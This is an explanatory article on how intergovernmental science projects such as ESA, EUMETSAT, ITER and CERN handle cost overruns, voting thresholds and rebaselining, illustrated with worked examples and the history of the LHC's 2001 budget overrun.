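# Cost-overrun limits and rebaselining in intergovernmental projects: the LHC, ITER and joint AI training

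## What is a cost baseline, and why do states limit overruns?

When governments jointly pay for a large scientific project, they agree at the start what to build, when it should be ready and what it will cost. This agreed scope, schedule and cost make up the project's baseline, and the agreed cost is called the cost baseline. Construction can take a decade or more, and because such projects are usually the first of their kind, the expected cost may rise a long way after the governments have committed. The amount above the approved cost is the cost overrun. Some treaties set an overrun threshold, a percentage at which the states must vote again or may leave.

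### Who decides and who manages

CERN, ITER, the European Space Agency and EUMETSAT have roughly the same structure, in which a council of state representatives makes decisions and a director-general manages.

CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, founded in 1954. It operates the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the largest proton collider ever built, where physicists discovered the Higgs boson in 2012. According to CERN, the council of its 25 member states approves the budget and appoints the director-general. CERN's *Our Governance* says that each state has two delegates, one from its government and one from its scientists, but only one vote.

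ITER is a fusion experiment under construction in southern France. Its doughnut-shaped machine will use magnets to hold a gas hot enough for hydrogen nuclei to fuse. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and the United States share the cost. ITER's *In a Few Lines* puts Europe's share of construction at 45.6% and each other member's at 9.1%. All seven sit on a council that, according to ITER's *Governance*, decides the total budget and appoints the director-general.

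The European Space Agency (ESA) carries out Europe's joint space programme. It lists 23 member states and a 2025 budget of €7.68 billion (ESA 2000, since updated). All members pay towards space science and general costs, but each chooses which optional programmes to join. According to ESA, ministers meet every two or three years to set the level of resources, and delegates to the same council adopt the budgets in between. A director general runs the agency.

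EUMETSAT operates Europe's weather satellites. Under the convention in EUMETSAT's *Basic Documents* (2026), the council adopts programmes and budgets, and the director-general carries them out on the council's instructions.

### A project of 1,000 million euros

Suppose that ten states agree to build a research facility in eight years for 1,000 million euros. That total is the financial envelope. Each year the council also adopts an annual budget, averaging 125 million euros. At EUMETSAT, for instance, adopting the annual budget is what obliges states to pay and allows the director-general to commit money. A project can stay within its annual budget and still be on course to exceed its envelope. If work is delayed, managers may spend less than planned this year even though the project will cost much more in total.

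Of the 1,000 million, 900 million is for work the engineers have identified. The other 100 million is contingency, a reserve for problems nobody has identified yet. A European expert group recommended in the European Commission's *Cost control and management issues of global research infrastructures* (2010) that partners agree at the outset on the size of this reserve and the terms on which managers may draw on it.

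Four years later the managers report that the project will cost 1,250 million, of which they have spent 450 million. The cost to completion is therefore 1,250 million if it includes money already spent, and 800 million if it does not. Both usages are common, so readers cannot interpret the figure without knowing which one applies.

The estimate is 25% above the envelope, but less than half of the increase is an overrun.

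| Part of the estimate | Million euros |
|---|---|
| Envelope that the states approved | 1,000 |
| Higher prices for the same work | 80 |
| An instrument that the states added later | 50 |
| Cost overrun on the original scope | 120 |
| New estimate | 1,250 |

The 80 million is inflation. Wages and materials cost more than when the states signed, so the project is paying more euros for the same things. To remove this effect, accountants state all costs in constant prices, meaning the prices of one chosen year. In July 2025, for example, the EUMETSAT council allowed spending of up to 13.4 million euros "at 2024 economic conditions" on early work for a satellite programme called EPS-Sterna. The quoted phrase, from a EUMETSAT (2026) resolution, sets 2024 as the price year. An organisation also needs an agreed index to convert one year's prices into another's. CERN's *Resolutions of Council, Committee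 of Council, Finance Committee, Scientific Committee and ECFA* includes one on a "Cost Variation Index" for 2006. Under ESA's convention, as published by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1981), the council also adjusts envelopes for price changes by a separate procedure.

The 50 million pays for an extra instrument that the states requested after approving the project. They still have to find the money, but nobody misjudged the cost of the original facility.

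This boundary is easy to blur in practice. A design change may add a capability or only make the original design work, and managers who don't want to report an overrun have a motive to describe the repair as an improvement. This matters because the European Commission's expert group judged late design changes after approval to be the most significant reason for past cost increases and delays in research infrastructures. The group wanted partners to freeze the design before construction began or accept the cost of later changes.

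The remaining 120 million is an overrun of 12%. The unforeseen problems cost 220 million, but the contingency covered the first 100 million and is now empty. With half the schedule left, prudent managers would ask for a new reserve on top of the 1,250 million.

This arithmetic can determine whether the states have to act. EUMETSAT's convention sets a threshold of 10%, and ESA's sets one of 20%. An overrun of 12% exceeds only EUMETSAT's threshold, whereas the headline figure of 25% would exceed both.

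Suppose the council now rebaselines the project by accepting the new estimate of 1,250 million as the approved cost and setting a later finishing date. ITER went through this in November 2024, when its council approved the overall approach of a new baseline to replace the one from 2016. Rebaselining is useful because it gives managers a plan they can follow, and delegates learn very little from reports against an obsolete plan. It also changes the approved cost against which overruns are measured. If the invented project later needs another 50 million for the same scope, its managers will report an overrun of 4%, although the overrun is about 17% when measured from the original approval.

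### Five ways to absorb an overrun

The council still has to cover the 120 million, and it can do so in five ways, which it may combine.

**New contributions.** The member states pay more, normally in proportion to their shares, so a state with a fifth of the project owes another 24 million. The money comes from national treasuries, and ultimately from taxpayers or from other things the ministry would have funded. States may cap the new money. At ESA's 2022 ministerial meeting, participating states announced limits on the cost overruns they would cover in a programme for the Ariane 5 rocket (ESA, 2022).

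Part of the increase may never reach the common budget. Members often make in-kind contributions, supplying components or services instead of cash, and at ITER these make up nine-tenths of the project's value. If a magnet costs more to manufacture than the member supplying it expected, that member usually pays the difference, and the central accounts may not show it. The European Commission's group advised partners to keep an adequate share of contributions in cash, because a project cannot pay unexpected bills with in-kind contributions.

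**Borrowing.** A loan lets work continue without raising this year's contributions. The states repay it later, with interest, from budgets that could have paid to operate the facility or build the next one. Governments treat borrowing as a serious step, and the councils of both EUMETSAT and ITER can approve loans only unanimously.

The states can keep paying 125 million a year and finish the project later. A ninth year brings in another 125 million, but the site and its staff cost money for as long as the project lasts. If that standing cost is 30 million a year, only 95 million of the extra year's money is left for the overrun, which is 25 million too little. The states therefore pay more in total, although no annual budget rises. The scientists who planned to use the facility have to wait, and some of them will have moved to other work by the time it opens.

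**Descoping** means removing parts of the project, such as an instrument, a spare or a second experimental hall. This hurts the users, who get a less capable machine, and the firms that expected to build the missing parts. The earlier the council decides, the more it can save. Cancelling an instrument saves nearly all its cost if construction hasn't started, but very little if the instrument is almost finished.

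**Cuts to other programmes.** An organisation with several programmes can cover an overrun in one by moving money from another. The loss then falls on people who had no part in the overrun, such as researchers on a smaller experiment. EUMETSAT's convention requires every member state to vote for a transfer between mandatory programmes. ESA's optional programmes leave more freedom. ESA recorded that in 2022 states funded some programmes by transferring contributions from others, though not necessarily to cover overruns. The ITER Organization has only one project, so a comparable cut has to come from its members' domestic research.

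Most of these choices can spare treasuries from having to pay more immediately, which is a large part of their appeal. They can also let a project stay within its approved cost while its users or neighbours bear the damage.

### Why set a limit, and why leave room below it

Delegates know far less about a project than its managers do. CERN's council typically meets four times a year and ITER's twice, while the managers are there every day and prepare the estimates and budgets that delegates vote on. Managers may also have reasons to be optimistic, since a low estimate helps win approval and a high one can put the whole project in doubt. With a threshold, delegates don't have to judge the engineering themselves, because the managers have to come back and explain once the expected cost passes the agreed figure. Delegates need to trust the figure, so the European Commission's group wanted the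 supervisory board to commission independent audits of the project's science, technology and management.

Delegates also answer to governments and parliaments that approved a particular sum. Some can vote only ad referendum, which means their vote counts once their government confirms it. Confirmation can be slow, as it was for EPS-Sterna. EUMETSAT noted that Belgium and France had voted but expected to confirm their votes only by the end of 2025, and that Hungary expected to vote by then. The programme could not formally begin until every member state had approved it, and the council's resolution took effect only on 19 January 2026. A government that has gone through this process to approve one sum will not want managers to exceed it without asking.

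States can also cause overruns themselves. Governments often want industrial contracts or particular technologies in return for their money, and they divide the work accordingly. The European Commission's group warned that this can fragment a design and make it slower and more expensive to build. The OECD, in a study of very large research infrastructures, traced some of ITER's delay and cost increases to misaligned goals and incentives resulting from its international structure. A cost limit doesn't fix these problems by itself, but it can bring states back into negotiations over the costs of their own compromises.

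If states voted on every increase, they would often delay the project, because large projects change all the time. A supplier fails, a test goes badly, or a building needs deeper foundations. If the invented project stopped for six months to wait for a council decision, its standing costs alone would be 15 million, which may be more than the increase itself. Where the rules require unanimity, a single government could hold up a minor correction to win a concession on something else.

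So states leave some room for budgets to change. Under the ITER Agreement, whose text accompanies the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), the council unanimously sets the total budget for each phase, together with "allowable ranges for adjustment". It then adopts each annual budget by consensus if possible and by weighted vote if not. The OECD's study supports combining firm commitments with some flexibility. Managers of large facilities reported that firm agreements had helped them through the pandemic and the rise in energy costs, but the study also found that rigid agreements become a liability when a project needs major changes. However, if a budget has room to grow, managers and contractors may come to count on the extra money.

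### Control points

A threshold is useful only if the states can still stop, shrink, delay or redirect the work when the project reaches it. A moment when they can do so is a control point. Some projects build control points into their approval process. The US Department of Energy's procedure, which the European Commission's group reproduced as a model, has separate approvals for the cost range, the performance baseline, the start of construction and the start of operations. In ESA's optional programmes, the participating states reassess the cost at the end of the project definition phase, if there is one, before most of the money is spent.

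States can also create a control point by limiting what they owe. The EUMETSAT council let work on EPS-Sterna start early to avoid the cost of waiting for every government. Until 1 October 2025, a cap of 13.4 million kept the members' risk small and known.

The annual budget is only sometimes a control point, because contracts run for longer than a year. When the managers of the invented project announce their estimate of 1,250 million, they have spent 450 million and may have signed contracts for another 500 million. In that case, the council can decide freely about only the remaining 300 million, and any further savings depend on what the contractors are willing to give up. If the managers had announced the same estimate at the end of the design work, with 60 million spent and no construction contracts signed, the council could have decided freely about 1,190 million.

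## What do the treaties say happens when costs rise?

When a project exceeds its agreed budget, a state that doesn't want to pay more may have a right to leave, a veto over the increase, or only a vote in which the others can outnumber it. ESA, EUMETSAT, ITER and CERN chose differently among these options, and the ITER and CERN treaties specify no overrun percentage.

### ESA: any state may leave above 20%

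ESA's exit rule covers only its optional programmes. For mandatory activities, the main text of the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Space Agency* (1975) requires the council to set funding unanimously, for five years at a time.

According to JAXA's *Annex III*, the Japanese space agency's copy of the annex on optional programmes, such a programme begins when a majority of all member states accepts the proposal. States that don't want to join then have three months to say so. The rest sign a declaration that sets out the programme's phases, its timetable, each state's share and an "indicative financial envelope". The declaration also fixes the amount and duration of the first binding commitment, so a state knows what it must pay at the start even though the full envelope is only indicative.

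Any participating state may withdraw if the reassessment after the project definition phase puts the cost more than 20% above the initial envelope. After that, no state may withdraw until the cumulative overrun exceeds 20% of the initial envelope, or of the revised envelope if the states set one at the reassessment. Accepting an increase at the reassessment therefore raises the baseline for measuring later overruns.

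Because the threshold applies to "cumulative" overruns, managers can't stay under it by asking for money in instalments. An overrun of 12% followed by another of 10% lets states withdraw, although neither would do so alone. Price changes don't count towards the threshold, so if a programme's cost rises by 30% and inflation explains half of the increase, no state can withdraw.

A majority decides on cost increases below the threshold. The council adopts the programme's annual budgets, within the envelope, by a two-thirds majority of the participating states. The annex sets no special majority for raising the envelope itself, so the convention's default of a simple majority of the states voting applies unless the programme's own rules set a special majority.

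A new phase needs a double majority, meaning two-thirds of the participating states, which must together provide at least two-thirds of the contributions. The states therefore decide between phases whether to continue, even when the programme is on budget. If the vote fails, the states that still want to go ahead can arrange to continue without the others. The same double majority can end a programme.

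Under Article V of the annex, a departing state keeps the rights that the participants had acquired by the date it left, and has no rights or duties in the rest of the programme. It can't take any hardware with it, because ESA owns the satellites and equipment on behalf of the participants. But it must go on paying its share of contracts for the phase in progress that the council had already authorised in that year's budget or earlier ones, so a state that leaves late in a phase may save very little.

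The participants can make leaving even more expensive by agreeing unanimously, in the original declaration, that a state that leaves must pay its full share of the initial envelope. Leaving then saves the state only its share of the overrun. A government has to read its programme's declaration as well as the 20% rule to know whether leaving would be useful.

### EUMETSAT: any state can block an overrun above 10%

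EUMETSAT's mandatory programmes supply the core satellite observations, and every member pays for them. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organisation for the Exploitation* (1986), as amended in 2000, lets the council approve an overrun of up to 10% in these programmes if the states in favour provide at least two-thirds of the contributions and make up at least half of the states voting. A larger overrun requires a unanimous vote of all the member states to raise the original envelope. The only exception is EUMETSAT's first programme, which had its own rules. EUMETSAT reprinted the article with the same wording in 2026.

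In the ordinary vote, a state that abstains counts as not voting, but the unanimity rule refers to all the member states without that qualification. On a plain reading, a single abstention or absence is therefore enough to block the increase.

A state that loses the ordinary vote must still pay, but Article 10 limits what members owe after such a vote to 110% of their contributions. The overrun clause, unlike ESA's, doesn't use the word "cumulative", so without this limit a majority might approve 8% one year and another 8% the next, and charge an unwilling state for both. With the limit, it could not charge that state for most of the second increase.

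The convention gives members no right to leave because of an overrun. A member can renounce the convention, but its departure takes effect for each programme only when that programme expires. A government that withheld money in protest would eventually lose its vote, because a state can't vote once its arrears exceed its contributions for the current year. It would also lose its veto, because the council ignores such a state when deciding whether a vote is unanimous.

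It is less clear what happens after a state uses the veto. The old envelope stays in force, and the council can keep adopting annual budgets within it by the ordinary vote. If the council fails to adopt a budget in time, the director-general can still spend up to a twelfth of the previous year's amount each month, within limits. The work therefore continues for a while, but without enough money to finish it. Reducing the programme's scope may not solve the problem, because amending its approved definition also requires unanimity. If one state wants a smaller programme and the others want a larger budget, each side needs the other's vote.

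### ITER: the council sets the range

Under ITER's treaty, the council must unanimously approve the total budget and the allowable ranges that the director-general proposes. The director-general must then keep each annual budget within the agreed total. The council can pass annual updates by weighted vote. According to the text that the European Commission published, each member's weight reflects its contributions, but the weights themselves and the majority needed are in the council's rules of procedure.

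The agreement gives no figure for the ranges, which could be 2% or 20%, so nobody can tell from the treaty how large an increase a majority may impose on an unwilling member. A total budget above the range needs every member's consent, as do changes to how the members divide the cost.

Article 9 of the full agreement, ITER (2006), requires the director-general to update the project plan and resource estimates every year. The estimates must cover both the resources already used and those still needed, so the council can see the total cost and the remaining cost. However, the treaty doesn't set a threshold above which a rising estimate gives members any new rights.

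Withdrawing from the ITER agreement gives a member little relief from a construction overrun. The agreement entered into force in October 2007, and no member could give notice of withdrawal for the first ten years. Europe, as the host, can't withdraw at all. Any other member can leave at the end of the financial year after the one in which it gives notice, but it still owes its contribution to the construction cost. If it leaves while the machine is operating, it also owes its share of the cost of dismantling the machine.

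The article doesn't specify whether "contribution to the construction cost" includes a share of increases the council approves after a member leaves. A departing government would have reason to argue for the amount as it stood on the day it left, and the remaining members for a larger one. The agreement leaves the details of a withdrawal to the ITER Organization, in consultation with the member concerned.

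### CERN: no percentage, but extra weight for the largest contributors

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) sets no threshold for cost overruns. When the council approves a new programme, it also defines the programme's financial terms, and any later change to those terms needs the approval of two-thirds of all member states. The annual budget needs two-thirds of the states voting. Under a financial protocol, a change that requires extra spending is not approved until the council has approved the director-general's estimate of the amount.

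The convention does allow a stricter limit. The council may set a minimum period during which states must take part in a programme, and a spending limit for that period. It can then change the limit only if no participating state votes against the change.

There is no sign that the CERN council set an overrun threshold for the Large Hadron Collider. CERN's *Draft Resolution Approval of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) Project*, which went before the council in December 1994, adds the LHC to the laboratory's basic programme and approves that programme as modified. It contains no cost figure, spending limit or overrun percentage. CERN (1994), the announcement of the council's decision on 16 December, doesn't mention an overrun threshold either.

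Adding the LHC to the basic programme also meant that a member state objecting to the collider's cost could avoid paying only by leaving CERN. The convention requires every member to take part in at least one programme within the basic programme, and the council had merged those programmes into one in 1978. A state could leave fairly quickly, at the end of the financial year after the one in which it gave notice.

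CERN instead limited the money coming in each year. The council froze the price adjustment of members' contributions for 1995 to 1997. From 1998 it expected to raise contributions by 1% a year while assuming inflation of 2%, so their purchasing power would keep falling. CERN planned to build the collider in two stages to stay within a constant budget. The council ordered a review, to be held before the end of 1997, of whether money from non-members would allow CERN to build the full machine at once. Under these limits, an overrun could lead to delay or borrowing instead of higher contributions.

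A companion CERN draft of June 1994 would have given individual states more power over new money. Since 1962 the council had used the Bannier procedure to plan budgets several years ahead. The draft would have treated five years of estimated contributions as firm. The council could have reduced them by a two-thirds vote but, apart from price adjustments, could have increased them only if no state objected. A single state could therefore have blocked any increase in contributions needed to cover an overrun, even one of 1%.

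The council also gave more power to the states that pay the most. Each state has one vote, so a group of small contributors could otherwise commit the money of a few large ones. In December 1994 the council applied a double majority to the Finance Committee's recommendations on the annual budget, the Bannier procedure and the price index. It can approve a recommendation from this committee, which includes all member states, on those subjects only if a majority of member states supports it and those states provide 70% of the budget.

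In *Meeting an Unprecedented Challenge*, CERN's director of research, Lorenzo Foà, also gave the figure as 70%, though a CERN draft from days before the vote had proposed two-thirds. The higher threshold makes it easier for large contributors to block a recommendation. At 70%, opponents can do so if together they pay more than 30% of the budget. Germany paid 22.5% at the time, so it needed only one partner paying slightly more than 7.5%. With a two-thirds threshold, that partner would have had to pay almost 11%.

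CERN has since extended and tightened the rule. In 2002, CERN's *Draft Council Resolution on an Additional Double Majority Procedure* cited expected growth in membership as one reason for extending it, since each new small member adds a vote but little money. Under the terms of reference in CERN (2022), the budget or the medium-term plan needs the support of states that pay 70% of the contributions of those present and 51% of all contributions. Abstentions count against the 70%.

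Large contributors can force a delay and a second negotiation, but they still don't quite have a veto. Under the rules of procedure in CERN (2023), the council sends a proposal back if the Finance Committee has not recommended it. If the committee refuses a second time, the council may vote anyway, and a budget then needs support from two-thirds of the states voting, regardless of what they pay. The other states could in theory overrule the large contributors at that point, but they would be committing money that those same contributors would have to provide.

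### One programme under four sets of rules

Suppose five states approve a programme of 1,000 million euros. Country A pays 28%, B pays 22%, C and D pay 20% each, and E pays 10%. Some years later, the same scope costs more at constant prices. E refuses to pay more, while the other four want to raise the budget and continue. The ITER row below assumes an invented allowable range of 10%, and the EUMETSAT row assumes a mandatory programme.

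| Rules | Overrun of 8% | Overrun of 15% | Overrun of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESA | E loses the vote and pays 8 million more | E loses the vote and pays 15 million more | E may leave |
| EUMETSAT | E loses the vote and pays 8 million more | E can block the increase | E can block the increase |
| ITER | E probably loses the vote and pays 8 million more | E can block the increase | E can block the increase |
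| CERN | E loses the vote and pays 8 million more | E loses the vote and pays 15 million more | E loses the vote and pays 25 million more, unless it leaves CERN |

At 8%, E loses everywhere only because no other state objects. If D also objected, the three states in favour would still provide 70% of the money. That is enough at EUMETSAT, which requires two-thirds of the contributions but only half of the states. It isn't enough for an annual budget at ESA or CERN, which needs two-thirds of the states, or four of the five.

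The rules differ most for the 15% overrun. Under ESA's rules E still has to stay and pay, whereas under EUMETSAT's it can block the increase by itself. The other four might approve the first 100 million, since the convention allows overruns up to that level to pass by ordinary vote, and E would then owe 10 million. The last 50 million would still need E's consent, although E's share of that is only 5 million.

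The others may be better off buying E's agreement than going without the money. EUMETSAT's council can accept voluntary contributions, so the others could offer to cover the 5 million themselves. E could also ask for something worth far more, such as a contract for one of its companies. How much E can get depends on how badly the others need the increase, not on how much E pays.

With a 25% overrun, ESA's rules allow E to leave. Suppose the council has already authorised contracts worth 600 million in a single phase. If E leaves, it pays 60 million in total, including what it has already paid, instead of the 125 million it would pay if it stayed. The remaining four have to cover the 65 million difference, so they pay 1,190 million between them instead of the 900 million they originally promised. Their bills rise by 32%, although the programme's cost has risen by only 25%.

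The same overrun gives every state the right to leave, and E's departure makes leaving more attractive to the others. If B also left on the same terms, the three remaining states would pay 56% more than they promised. They would probably agree on a smaller programme before that happened. If the original declaration had required departing states to pay their full share of the initial envelope, E would owe 100 million, and the other four would pay 28% more than they promised. That clause would protect the states that stay, and E would save only 25 million by leaving.

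### A right to leave, a veto and a vote

A right to leave limits how much the departing state loses, but doesn't stop the project. The threat to leave is stronger the more the state contributes. If A left the ESA programme instead of E, it would owe 168 million for the contracts already authorised, and the remaining four would face bills 50% higher than they had promised, so they would have good reason to offer A a cheaper design. E's threat is much weaker, because the other states could replace its money more easily.

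A veto gives A and E the same power. Unlike a right to exit, it also protects states that want to remain in the project but reject its new price. But late in construction, no state can safely use its veto unless there is another workable plan, because refusing to pay may leave it with a share of an unfinished facility. A government that understands this may vote for an increase it would have rejected two years earlier.

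Of the three, an ordinary vote makes it easiest to keep a project going, because one reluctant government can't hold it up. How well it protects the minority depends on whether the rules count contributions or states. In the invented programme, if A paid 35%, it could block an 8% overrun by itself under EUMETSAT's rules, because the other four would provide less than two-thirds of the contributions. EUMETSAT avoids this in its optional programmes by counting no state's share as more than 30%. At ESA, the vote on an annual budget counts only the number of participating states, so A would lose to the other four even if it paid for half the programme.

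The rules for ending a project can matter as much as those for paying more. ESA's participating states can end an optional programme if states with two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the contributions agree. The ITER Agreement allows early termination only if all parties agree. One ITER member can therefore refuse a larger budget while another refuses to close the project, and neither can outvote the other.

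## Why did the LHC go over budget in 2001, and what did the CERN Council do?

In September 2001 CERN's managers told the member states that the LHC would need about 850 million Swiss francs more than its 2,600 million budget. CERN's convention contained no overrun threshold, so the states had to work out a response as they went. Over the next fifteen months they asked for a solution without higher contributions, sent in outside reviewers and approved a new plan. Under the plan, CERN cut its other research and took longer to pay for the collider.

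### The bargain of 1996

In December 1994 the council approved a plan to build the collider in two stages and finish it in 2008. On 20 December 1996 it decided to build the machine in one stage and start it in 2005. According to CERN (1996), offers from non-member states made this possible. The United States was to contribute $530 million to the accelerator and its two largest experiments, and Japan, India, Russia and Canada also promised support. Physics Today's *CERN Council Decides to Build LHC Now* (1997) gave the cost as 2,600 million francs.

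At the same meeting, the member states cut their contributions to CERN. Germany had asked for a reduction in August. It already paid a discounted rate because of the cost of reunification, and the other members refused to give it a further discount, so they discussed a cut for everyone instead. Britain and a few others joined Germany in asking for a steep cut. Germany also threatened to leave CERN and rejoin on different terms. Germany and Britain together paid more than a third of the budget, and Christopher Llewellyn Smith, the director-general at the time, told Physics Today that outvoting them would not have led to a stable solution.

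The states agreed to cut their contributions by 7.5% in 1997, 8.5% from 1998 to 2000 and 9.3% from 2001, relative to what they had foreseen in 1994. Through 2008, these cuts add up to slightly more than one full year of contributions. Roger Cashmore, CERN's director of research for collider programmes, later put the loss at 900 million francs in Physics Today's *CERN Grapples with LHC Cost Hike* (2001). That is over a third of the collider's price.

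The council did not cut the LHC's budget, so the cut fell on everything else at CERN. Staff took a 2.5% pay cut in 1997 in return for extra leave, and CERN closed two experimental facilities, the OMEGA spectrometer and the Low Energy Antiproton Ring. Managers could spread the payments for the collider until 2008, three years after its planned start, and could take out bank loans. CERN planned these measures before the LHC went over budget.

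The budget also had no contingency. Bernard de Wit, a Dutch delegate, said so openly at the time, and warned that some things were beyond control. He was reassured that the other member states knew about the risk, because he thought this meant they were willing to share responsibility for it.

### How the extra cost came to light

The LHC needed 1,232 large superconducting magnets, called dipoles, to bend its proton beams around a 27-kilometre tunnel. Magnets accounted for nearly half of the collider's expected cost. In 1999 CERN invited firms to bid for a first batch. Luciano Maiani, by then director-general, recalls in *The LHC Timeline* (2017), an oral history, that the offers were about twice the planned price. The project leader, Lyn Evans, advised him to reject them. Evans thought the firms were charging for the risk of making something unfamiliar and would ask for less once CERN had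 built more prototypes. When firms bid for the full order in the summer of 2001, the price was well below the 1999 level but still about 30% above the plan.

Until then the council had mostly heard good news. In December 2000, Maiani (2000), in *CERN in the year 2000*, told delegates that orders were going out on schedule and within budget, although the slides noted some extra cost on individual items. On 16 June 2001, CERN's *1754 Days to the LHC and counting!* (2001) reported that the laboratory had awarded contracts for some 70% of the total LHC cost and paid 30%. Three days later Maiani (2001), in *Talk to the Staff*, showed a chart with 1,503 million of about 2,200 million francs committed by the end of May.

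The same slides contained several warnings. Civil engineering was running over budget. The draft budget for 2002 had a deficit of 96 million francs, and CERN's plans could not cover the cost of the computers that would process the LHC's data. The magnet contract was still open, and a review of the cost to completion was under way.

By late 2000, even delaying the LHC was expensive. Physicists asked to run CERN's older collider, LEP, for one more year because they thought they had seen signs of the Higgs boson, but the LHC needed LEP's tunnel. Maiani's report to the council put the cost of the extra year at 110 million francs, including 70 million for penalties, rescheduling and similar costs. The council would not provide extra money, and LEP closed.

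The cost review ran from March to the end of August 2001, according to CERN's *Message from the Director General Final costs to completion of LHC* (2001). Each group building part of the collider reported what it had spent and what it still needed. Maiani describes the earlier estimating method as "planning for success". If a group asked for 100, the managers wrote down 80 and left the group to find the savings. He tried the same method in 2001, but the groups refused to sign for 80, which convinced him that the extra cost was real.

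He also asked for estimates of work that nobody had properly costed, such as computing, installation, waste disposal and improvements to the smaller accelerators that feed the LHC. CERN had always treated these as general laboratory expenses. The total came to 850 million francs. The following breakdown comes from Physics Today, with the figure for smaller items calculated by subtracting the items it listed from the total.

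| Source of the shortfall | Million francs |
|---|---|
| Magnet assembly | 180 |
| Unplanned magnet prototypes | 150 |
| Outside contractors | 150 |
| Computing | 120 |
| Digging the cavern for the CMS experiment | 70 |
| CERN's share of the detectors | 50 |
| Missing money from non-member states | 50 |
| Smaller items | 80 |
| Total | 850 |

The cost of the prototypes surprised even Maiani. Evans had spent 120 million francs on them with the previous director-general's permission, and Maiani had authorised about 20 million more in 1999. The original plan was to charge this spending to the laboratory's general budget, but it had ended up in the LHC's accounts. Unnamed sources told Physics Today that the magnet manufacturers had inflated their prices.

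### Was the overrun 18% or 33%?

The full 850 million francs is about 33% of the 2,600 million budget. Maiani told Physics Today that only 480 million of it was for things in the original LHC budget, an overrun of 18%. If CERN had had a 20% limit like ESA's, the states could have acted once the overrun passed 520 million. Maiani's figure is 40 million below that limit, and the full 850 million is 330 million above it.

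*Making the LHC* (Maiani, 2014) compares the figures Maiani gave delegates in September 2001 with revised ones. The comparison shows which items account for the overrun.

| Items counted | Million francs | Share of 2,600 million |
|---|---|---|
| Machine and experimental areas | 480 | 18% |
| Machine, areas and prototypes | 630 | 24% |
| All extra costs, including computing, detectors and waste | 810 | 31% |
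| All extra costs plus missing contributions from non-members | 850 | 33% |

Adding the cost of the prototypes alone takes the overrun past 20%. CERN had planned to charge them to a different account, but they were prototypes of the LHC's own magnets, and CERN made many of them to lower the price of the final magnets. There seems to be little reason to leave them out of the collider's cost.

Computing is more debatable because the 1996 budget did not include it. The managers could argue that it was never part of the price the states approved. A finance ministry could reply that it had agreed to pay for a working experiment, and that a collider is of little use if nobody can analyse its data. The 40 million in missing contributions meant that the members had to cover more of the cost themselves, but it did not make the collider more expensive. Under a strict definition it would not be a cost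 overrun, although the effect on a treasury would be much the same.

A threshold would therefore have led to an argument about accounting before any state gained a new right. The managers would have had the advantage because they knew which account held each cost.

CERN's managers could also make the reported overrun smaller by subtracting savings elsewhere. In January 2002 they gave the outside reviewers a new table with 927 million francs of extra costs and missing contributions. From this they deducted 187 million for cuts in research and development and in maintenance, which left 740 million, or 28% of the original budget. The collider still cost the same, but other parts of CERN were going to pay for some of it. A rule that allowed such deductions would make an overrun look smaller whenever managers cut another programme to help pay for it.

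Most of the other percentages published at the time fit one of these counts. After the September meetings, the chairman of the Committee of Council, where delegates prepare the council's decisions, wrote of a final cost "some 20%" above the 1996 budget, close to Maiani's 18%. Physics World's *Collider costs shake CERN* reported that the accelerator would now cost 3,100 million francs, also a rise of about 20%. It also reported at least 100 million more for detectors and 120 million for computing, which brings the increase to about 28%, apparently without the prototypes. In the same article, Cashmore spoke of a 25% increase.

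In December, Physics World's *CERN to find funds for costly collider* (2001) reported a 20% rise and an accelerator cost of 3,700 million francs. These figures are inconsistent, because a 20% rise from 2,600 million gives only 3,120 million. The larger figure may come from Maiani's September slides, in which he brought the total extra cost above 1,000 million by including research on future accelerators that the LHC did not need.

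All these percentages leave out the salaries of CERN's own staff, which the laboratory did not include in its project costs until 2002. No percentage published in 2001 therefore measured the overrun in everything the states were paying for. Leaving out salaries also makes work by CERN's employees look free. Robert Aymar, who led the outside review, told Physics Today (*Recipe for LHC Success*, 2002) that the omission could lead to bad decisions about whether to do a job in-house or hire a contractor.

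### From the first report to the review

Maiani presented the figures to the Finance Committee on 19 September 2001. He remembers that the Dutch delegate asked him to resign immediately and that the French were very upset, while some other delegations wanted to hear what he would propose. He later decided that it had been a mistake to include the future research in the same presentation, because delegates saw a single figure of more than a billion francs.

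The council asked the managers for a budget and schedule that would complete the LHC without increasing contributions. The managers first asked for 4% more, which the member states disliked. Ian Halliday, a British delegate, told Physics Today that the timing was terrible for his country, which had just submitted a budget request fixing its research funding through 2006. Paying more for the LHC would also reduce the chance of funding for the next collider.

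Within two days of the September meeting, the managers decided to recover about 180 million francs from other research and maintenance. They also set up five internal task forces to look for savings. On 6 November Maiani apologised to the Finance Committee and accepted full responsibility. He told delegates that CERN would deliver the collider within the agreed budget if the council insisted, but that this might not be best for the laboratory in the long term.

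Delegates at that meeting also discussed whether outsiders should check the estimate. Maiani was confident in his figures but came to support a review. He thought it would restore the council's trust and help delegates defend the project to their governments, even if it put his management under outside control.

On 14 December 2001 the council made three decisions relevant to the overrun (CERN, 2001). It approved the contracts for the dipole magnets, the last major purchase for the accelerator. It created an External Review Committee to examine the LHC and the rest of CERN's research. It also adopted a 2002 budget of 1,060 million francs but froze 5% of it, or 53 million, until the managers could show how their spending fitted a new long-term plan. CERN Courier's *CERN reacts to increased LHC costs* (2002) called the freeze unusual.

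The order of these decisions limited what the review could achieve. The council approved the magnet contracts, which had done most to reveal the overrun, three months before the reviewers' interim report was due. CERN did not plan to award the contracts until March, once it knew when the superconducting cable would arrive, so the states still had a short time to change their minds, but there is no sign that they considered it. Hermann Schunck, the council's German vice-president, said everyone involved would do everything not to endanger the LHC. He contrasted its position with that of the Superconducting Super Collider, which the United States had cancelled in 1993.

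The budget freeze gave the council some control over the managers. The 53 million francs it withheld was too little to stop the LHC, but the laboratory would need the money during the year. The council could release it in parts as the managers produced acceptable plans.

### The review and the new plan

Aymar directed ITER, which was still a design project at the time. He chose eight other members, including physicists, research managers and an official from the French finance ministry, from the member states' nominations. They held six plenary sessions of two or three days each, and Aymar said in CERN Bulletin's *A view from outside* that they also listened to employees who contacted them unofficially.

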